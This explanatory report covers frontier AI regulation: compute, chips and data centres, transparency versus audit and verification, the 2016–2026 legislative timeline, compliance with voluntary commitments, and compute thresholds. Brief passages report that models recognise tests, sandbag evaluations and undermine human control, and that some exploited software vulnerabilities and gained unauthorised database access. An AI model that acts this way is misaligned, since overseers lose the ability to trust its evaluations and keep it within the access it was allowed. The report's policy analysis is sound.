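# Regulating frontier AI: what to target, what to disclose and how to verify it

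## How frontier AI is built, and where rules can apply

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply, or propose to apply, to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. The "frontier" is the highest level of capability reached so far, so it moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes, also defines the term by capability and sets no fixed figure for computing power. Statutes tend to be narrower, because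 officials have to be able to tell whether the law covers a given model. They usually go by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

Lawmakers single out frontier models because of a few severe risks. One is that the models could help people make weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Another risk is cyberattack, for which the evidence is firmer. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The most disputed risk is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody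 has a clear way to regain it. The same experts judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems were not capable of this. By July 2026, however, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) called AI behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing, partly because some models can recognise a test.

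Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who summed up a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, pointed out that everyday harms of AI such as discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. An employer can discriminate with a simple scoring program, for example. Rules aimed at the frontier do not address most of these harms, so a government that wants to reduce them also needs other laws.

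### Chips, data centres and training

Building a frontier model starts with hardware that few firms can supply. According to Atradius, a trade credit insurer, the industry depends on Nvidia in the United States for chip design, ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of two scarce components, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Governments can therefore regulate chips at a small number of factories and borders. In 2025 the United States was restricting exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But a sale is hard to reverse, and the seller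 has little control over what the chips are used for once they are abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. This helps regulators, because a company that rents out chips also holds records of a large training run, so they can seek information from that company as well as from the developer.

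Data centres are the easiest stage to see from outside. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records, and their cooling equipment is very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, which is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its data covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute as of September 2026. Even a complete map would not show which sites are training models, because one site can run many jobs for many users, and a photograph of a cooling plant does not distinguish a training run from ordinary customer traffic.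 At this stage no new model exists, and the owner can still leave the building idle or use it for other work.

Developers train their models out of public view. A developer collects and filters an enormous body of text, images and code, then "pre-trains" the model on it. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is essentially a very large file of numbers, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Outsiders may know that a data centre is busy, but not what data went into the run or what the run is for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five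 leading developers devote to research, training and running their models, but its estimates are company totals and do not describe individual runs.

The developer can stop a run at any time and delete the result, losing the money already spent. Some choices made during training are harder to reverse. Developers who want a model without dangerous knowledge do best to filter the data beforehand, since methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something are still fragile. Some proposals therefore put checks inside the training phase. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* (short title), a 2025 proposal, sets out tests during and after the run, and a checkpoint at release where regulators could eventually refuse permission.

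In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. Models acquire much of their tendency to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests at this stage. The developer alternates between adjusting the model and testing it until the results are good enough, and may well continue after release. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, so the model customers use may differ slightly from the one that passed a test a few months earlier.

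### Use inside the company, release and products

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Such systems already do real work; by the time the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reported that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. An internal system may also be riskier than the public version, because companies use "helpful-only" models that comply with any request and may give internal systems access to proprietary code or the ability to launch training runs.

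Internal use is probably the stage at which outsiders know least relative to what is at stake. They learn only what the company chooses to tell them, because internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, researchers' tests and press stories that soon follow a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by proposing that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. In principle the company can switch off an internal model at once, unless someone has stolen a copy, but the code the model has written and any design choices it has contributed to its successor stay in use. Developers also now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and the Singapore Consensus warns that human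 staff may struggle to understand this oversight.

Developers release models in one of two ways. Most of the leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and let people use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer can then log use, filter answers, ban a customer, retrain the model or withdraw it. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, but they see only its outputs, and some companies' terms of service prohibit safety research. Withdrawing the model does not retrieve outputs people already have or undo "distillation", in which someone trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

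The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, study it, change it and run it on their own machines. This greatly benefits researchers and smaller firms, and it allows much closer outside scrutiny than an API does. But publishing the weights is the only step in developing and releasing a model that nobody can reverse. Users can remove the model's safeguards with relative ease and run it where no one is monitoring. A rule about open weights therefore has to take effect before publication. The Singapore Consensus put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that only closed models have today could be free to download within about a year.

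Finally, companies build the model into products. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, which have included GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. A hospital or bank that buys access decides what the model does there, whose data it uses and who supervises it, but knows little about how the developer trained it. Medical or banking regulators can examine the product and order its withdrawal. But a fault in the underlying model may affect every product built on it at once, and only the developer is in a good position to repair it. The developer can see little of what its customers do with the model, and almost nothing once the weights are public.

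### The information gap

Regulators start out knowing little about a frontier model. The developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests, but it keeps much of this private. Outside scientists cannot check by rebuilding the model, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars they do not have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in the world.

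The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil. Cigarette makers promoted doubt in public about the harms of smoking after their own research had confirmed them, and ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The comparison is a fair warning about incentives, but it is limited because those companies knew about the harms, and AI developers often do not. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and good test results are a weak guide to behaviour in use. A law can compel a company to disclose what it has found, but making the company investigate in the first place takes a different kind of rule.

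There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping attackers from learning how the safeguards work. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials must know an internal system exists before they can demand information about it. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site. This lack of information leaves lawmakers with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Few governments are well equipped to make this choice. In a survey of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in their ability to test models, verify claims or hold anyone to account.

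### Transparency, evaluation, audit and verification

People often use these four words loosely and substitute one for another, which causes a good deal of confusion in the debate. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with a certain amount of compute and that the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen.

Transparency means that the developer publishes the two statements, or sends them to an authority in confidence, and the reader has to take its word for them. This is cheap and quick to arrange, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

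Evaluation means testing the model. Biologists might question it for a week, or a program might give it thousands of laboratory problems. The developer, a contractor or a government institute can run the tests, so an evaluated model has not necessarily been tested independently. Models can underperform in tests, an effect that researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Testing also cannot show whether the compute figure is right.

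In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether it has met its duties. Brundage and colleagues argue that this requires deep and secure access to non-public material, such as training records, internal decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor could discover, for example, that the company ran ten pathogen tests and published only the three that came out well. Auditors may also run their own evaluations, but unless they investigate very thoroughly, they still depend on records that the company made.

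Verification, in the strict sense, lets an outsider confirm a claim without relying on the word of the party that made it. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any check on a specific claim, including an auditor's. The strict sense is closer to the one used in arms control, and Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat. To check the compute figure, inspectors might re-run parts of the training and compare the declared work with the chips' power consumption. To check the pathogen claim, they would need to know that the model tested was the one customers use, which they could establish by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights taken during testing and in deployment. Much of the equipment has not been built or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains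 that no outsider can currently recompute a model from its ingredients and compare fingerprints to check for tampering.

### Four candidate triggers

A law has to name a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a model, a developer or a use under the rule. A compute threshold applies once a developer has used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model. A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can do certain things, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of which models it builds. Use-based regulation applies to how and where people use an AI system, such as in hiring or medical diagnosis, regardless of the underlying model.

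The choice of trigger also affects when a duty can begin. A company's spending can be measured before it has trained anything, and the company can forecast the compute for a training run while planning it. Capability can be tested only once a model exists, and a trigger based on use can apply only once someone has a purpose for the model. Toner and Fist described two ways for lawmakers to combine triggers. They could start with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and add criteria that bring in more models, or start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be exempt.

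## How far binding rules have lagged behind AI, 2016 to 2026

In the first few years of AI policy, governments and researchers wrote non-binding principles, so nobody had to decide what should trigger a rule. In October 2016, seven months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the Obama White House reported that the people it had consulted generally agreed that broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at that time. Ten years later, the European Union and a few American states have written binding rules for frontier developers. Some of those rules have yet to take effect, and the EU postponed another set less than a week before it was due to apply.

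### From principles to law

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, signed them. In May 2019, 42 governments endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Neither set of principles was legally binding, although EU legislators later borrowed heavily from the OECD's definition of an "AI system".

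A company made the first real decision about whether a language model was too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly fluent paragraphs, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. No law required OpenAI to withhold the model or stage its release.

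On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a comprehensive law that sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few practices and place heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal had no category for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the European Parliament and the member states had to add duties for such models to a bill they were already considering.

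While they negotiated, the United States asked companies for promises. Seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models with outside experts, protect model weights and report publicly on capabilities and limits. They meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration placed no duties on developers.

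President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports on these subjects, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so the first binding American rule for frontier developers lasted less than 15 months. The commitments of 2023 stayed in place.

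At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a second, more specific set of promises by signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework naming the risks it would treat as intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the first international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt but said governments would have to back it with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

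The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not fine the developers of those models until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Most of the high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) records the member states' final approval on 29 June and publication on 24 July. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until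 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the EU wanted technical standards, guidelines and national authorities to be in place first. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, as SAIG's *Tijdlijn EU AI-verordening* noted while the deal was still provisional.

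American states filled part of the gap left by the revoked order. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) traces it to the failure of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

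China still has no single national AI law either. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as reported in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, already had a draft AI law on its work plan in 2023, and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) describes a pledge in May 2026 to accelerate the legislation. The five-year plan published in March 2026 had also called for life-cycle risk management, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

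Although China lacks such a statute, its ministries regulate AI through narrower measures that they can issue quickly. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists rules introduced or implemented in 2026 for AI agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of generated content. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that the legislature had also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026.

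### Measuring the lag

The table below gives the dates of the main binding rules and, in brackets, some of the strongest models the public could use at the time. No single ranking of models covers the whole period, so these names are a rough guide. The table includes China's 2023 measures on generative AI services for comparison.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First enforceable | Months from proposal to enforcement |
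|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 (GPT-3) | 13 June 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus) | Act: 1 August 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet); these duties: 2 August 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 August 2026 (GPT-5.6) | 63 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 (GPT-3) | 13 June 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus) | Act: 1 August 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2 December 2027; originally 2 August 2026 | 79; originally 63 |
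| Executive Order 14110 | No public proposal | 30 October 2023 (GPT-4) | 30 October 2023 (GPT-4) | Late January 2024 (GPT-4); revoked 20 January 2025 (o1) | 3, from signature |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 (o1) | 29 September 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 1 January 2026 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5) | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3) | December 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro) | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2027 | 22 |
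| China, generative AI services | 11 April 2023 (GPT-4) | July 2023 (GPT-4) | 15 August 2023 (GPT-4) | 15 August 2023 | 4 |

The AI Act took 38 months from the Commission's proposal to adoption and 39 to entry into force. No one could fine the developer of a general-purpose model under it until 63 months after the proposal, and the wait for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 79 months. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties about twelve months after introduction.

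This comparison makes California look faster than it was. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of the state's bills, and the wait was about 23 months if we count from February 2024, when he introduced the one that was vetoed. The European figure includes a long period when the bill had no rules for general-purpose models. A common starting point is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made the subject urgent. California's duties for frontier developers became enforceable 37 months after that date, and Europe's after 44 months. European developers had a legal duty to comply after 32 months, though they did not yet face fines. Most of the apparent four-year difference therefore comes from the choice of starting date.

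Enforcement can start later than the date a rule becomes enforceable. National market surveillance authorities, which police much of the AI Act, received their powers on 2 August 2026. But as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out, in practice they can start work only in countries that have set them up.

Several generations of models appeared even during California's quick legislative process. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the European duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Legislators can cope with this pace if they avoid writing rules around particular products. The White House commitments of July 2023 show the problem with doing so. They covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. Two months later,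 according to Wang and colleagues, the White House had changed the scope to any model more powerful than a company's own best model.

The fastest rules in the table came from officials who did not need a legislature. Chinese agencies went from a public draft to a rule in force in four months, and Biden's order produced its first reporting duties within about three months. But a later president can cancel such an order just as quickly. The AI Act took far longer and has so far survived, although the EU postponed part of it only eight months after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

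### How well companies kept their promises

For most of the decade, voluntary promises were the main constraint on frontier developers outside China. Researchers have checked both large sets of these promises, and they studied the White House commitments more carefully.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

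Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Scores for protecting model weights from theft averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to be consistent with its statement that no company earned full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

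The scores could be too low or too high. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, so a firm that scored zero for protecting its model weights may still have guarded them well. Companies that make no audio or image models, meanwhile, got full marks for watermarking. It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the second group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, part of the 53% reflects what companies would have done without any promise.

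The Seoul commitments are easier to test because they had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) uses the same tracker and lists six companies that complied fully, four that complied in part and six that fell short, so both counts rest on one group's opinionated grades.

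By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, identifies the eight. Six, among them Mistral and Inflection, had published nothing similar. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

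The twelve published frameworks commit the companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Companies typically wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several also measured their own risk relative to their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their commitments.

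Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, so nobody should expect a two-year-old practice to score near 100%. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, were also scoring the companies against a model framework that some of the researchers had helped to write. Existing industry practice is a more useful benchmark, and a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, so technical difficulty explains only some of the gap. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promise in their documents, and the companies' actual conduct could be better or worse.

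Since then the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous, has weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C-plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers choose the safety controls. These are fair reasons to discount the letter grades, but they barely affect the finding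 about pauses, which rests on changes the companies made to their own documents.

Competition probably explains much of the retreat. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates several governance regimes and finds voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six dimensions, points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety. The signatories at Asilomar had worried about this. Legal deadlines seem to have the opposite effect. In its index, the Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is a modest result, since the Institute also finds that the new frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, but they appeared before any regulator had fined anyone.

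### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The case for starting early is that law takes one to five years and promises erode in the meantime. The main objection dates from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to control when it is young, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" is the same problem applied to AI.

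People who would rather wait to regulate fear that legislators will lock in bad rules. A statute drafted around today's models may burden harmless models later and miss dangerous ones, and it becomes hard to change once companies have built compliance departments around it and officials have grown attached to it. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which he thought would not keep pace with technological change. Tran reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta also lobbied against the milder SB 53, arguing that it would duplicate other reporting and stifle innovation.

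Those who would act early also worry about lock-in, but their concern is that the technology will become locked in. Bommasani and colleagues draw this lesson from the internet, where early technical and policy choices shaped everything built on them. They also count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of comparable industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. So the two camps partly disagree about what would justify a law, and more observation will not necessarily lead them to agree.

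The AI Act is the first camp's best example, because drafting early lost the EU time and some credibility. The Commission's early draft did not anticipate the most important development in the field, which came 19 months later. The Parliament and the member states then adopted a date for the high-risk duties that depended on unfinished standards, and companies could not be sure until late July 2026 whether the duties would bind them in August.

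However, bad rules have not stayed fixed. Legislators added general-purpose models before the Act passed, and the EU rewrote its timetable within two years of the Act's entry into force. A new president cancelled Executive Order 14110. Frontier AI regulation has so far been unstable, and a company planning a data centre might reasonably complain more about that than about rigidity. But two years is a short time for a statute, and most of these changes removed or delayed duties, which may be easier than adding them. The Omnibus did add one prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* dates the ban to 2 December 2026. By then such tools had been in wide use for years and had already harmed people, which fits the second camp's fear rather well.

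The record is more mixed for the severe risks that motivate frontier regulation. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months and the feared wave of fake text did not follow, which suggests that developers and experts can be wrong about which model is dangerous. California's delay after the SB 1047 veto also did no obvious damage. No known catastrophe of the kind the bill addressed occurred in the 15 months before SB 53 took effect, and the state got a law with broader support. Tran names several critics of the first bill who praised the second as more balanced, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball. This is decent evidence for waiting a year if legislators use the time to improve the draft, but much weaker evidence for waiting when models are more capable.

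Evidence has since accumulated quickly. Singer and colleagues write that in the year after SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" as models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These were smaller incidents, which is better than the early-action camp feared because legislators can learn from them without a disaster, but there is no guarantee that similar incidents would precede the use of a biological weapon.

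A legislature that started work in November 2026, with those incidents as evidence, would have an enforceable law in late 2027 if it moved as fast as California did with SB 53, or in early 2032 if it moved at the AI Act's pace. Waiting for evidence is therefore much safer for a government that can legislate in a year than for one that needs five, and the slower government has more reason to start before the evidence is complete.

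SB 53 is partly an attempt to avoid the choice. Lawmakers made the first duties light enough that mistakes in them would do little harm, and designed them to produce the information needed for later rules. They also told the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but the legislature still has to pass them.

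## Setting a training-compute threshold

Frontier AI laws passed so far rely mainly on a training-compute threshold to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most advanced models all use one, as did Executive Order 14110 before it was revoked.

### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer runs the model forwards to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, which are mostly its weights. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

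C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of floating-point operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take an imaginary company, Developer A, whose model has 5 × 10^11 active parameters (500 billion) and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion):

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The word "active" matters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's main threshold.

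A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed they achieved. If Developer A ran 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at half of peak speed, its training run would take about 94 days.

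The Commission accepts any estimation method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For Developer A, that means a range from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. The whole range is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the uncertainty makes no difference in the EU. But the range includes the American threshold of 10^26, and SB 53 prescribes no method of estimation, so a company this close to the threshold could honestly arrive at an estimate on either side of it.

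### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequence | Developer A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 1,200 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 12 times |
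| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports, with a revenue test for the fullest duties | 1.2 times |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | 1.2 times |

The EU's lower threshold exists because the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, and Commission officials wanted a test that companies could apply easily. Their draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. They raised it after deciding that some of the small models they had used as examples, which academics and non-profits had built for research, were not representative. Eight widely used models with roughly 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters had taken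 between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the officials settled on 10^23. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model can count even if it is below the threshold.

At 10^25 floating-point operations, the European Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate their chips before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. A notification can therefore arrive before there is a model to test. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must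 supply the evidence, and its duties continue while officials decide. It can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards.

Proposals for international treaties use a wider range of thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Developer A's model, which is only just large enough for SB 53 to apply, would be illegal under the two stricter proposals. Under the other two, it would need a licence or monitoring, which they require from 10^25 FLOP.

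### Modified models and other hard cases

Developers keep working on a model after pre-training, and other companies adapt it. The EU treats all the original developer's work as part of the same model, so the compute is added together. Another company becomes the legal "provider" of a modified version, and responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Developer A's model, that limit is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If Developer A kept its compute secret, customers who could not estimate it would therefore face a limit twelve times lower.

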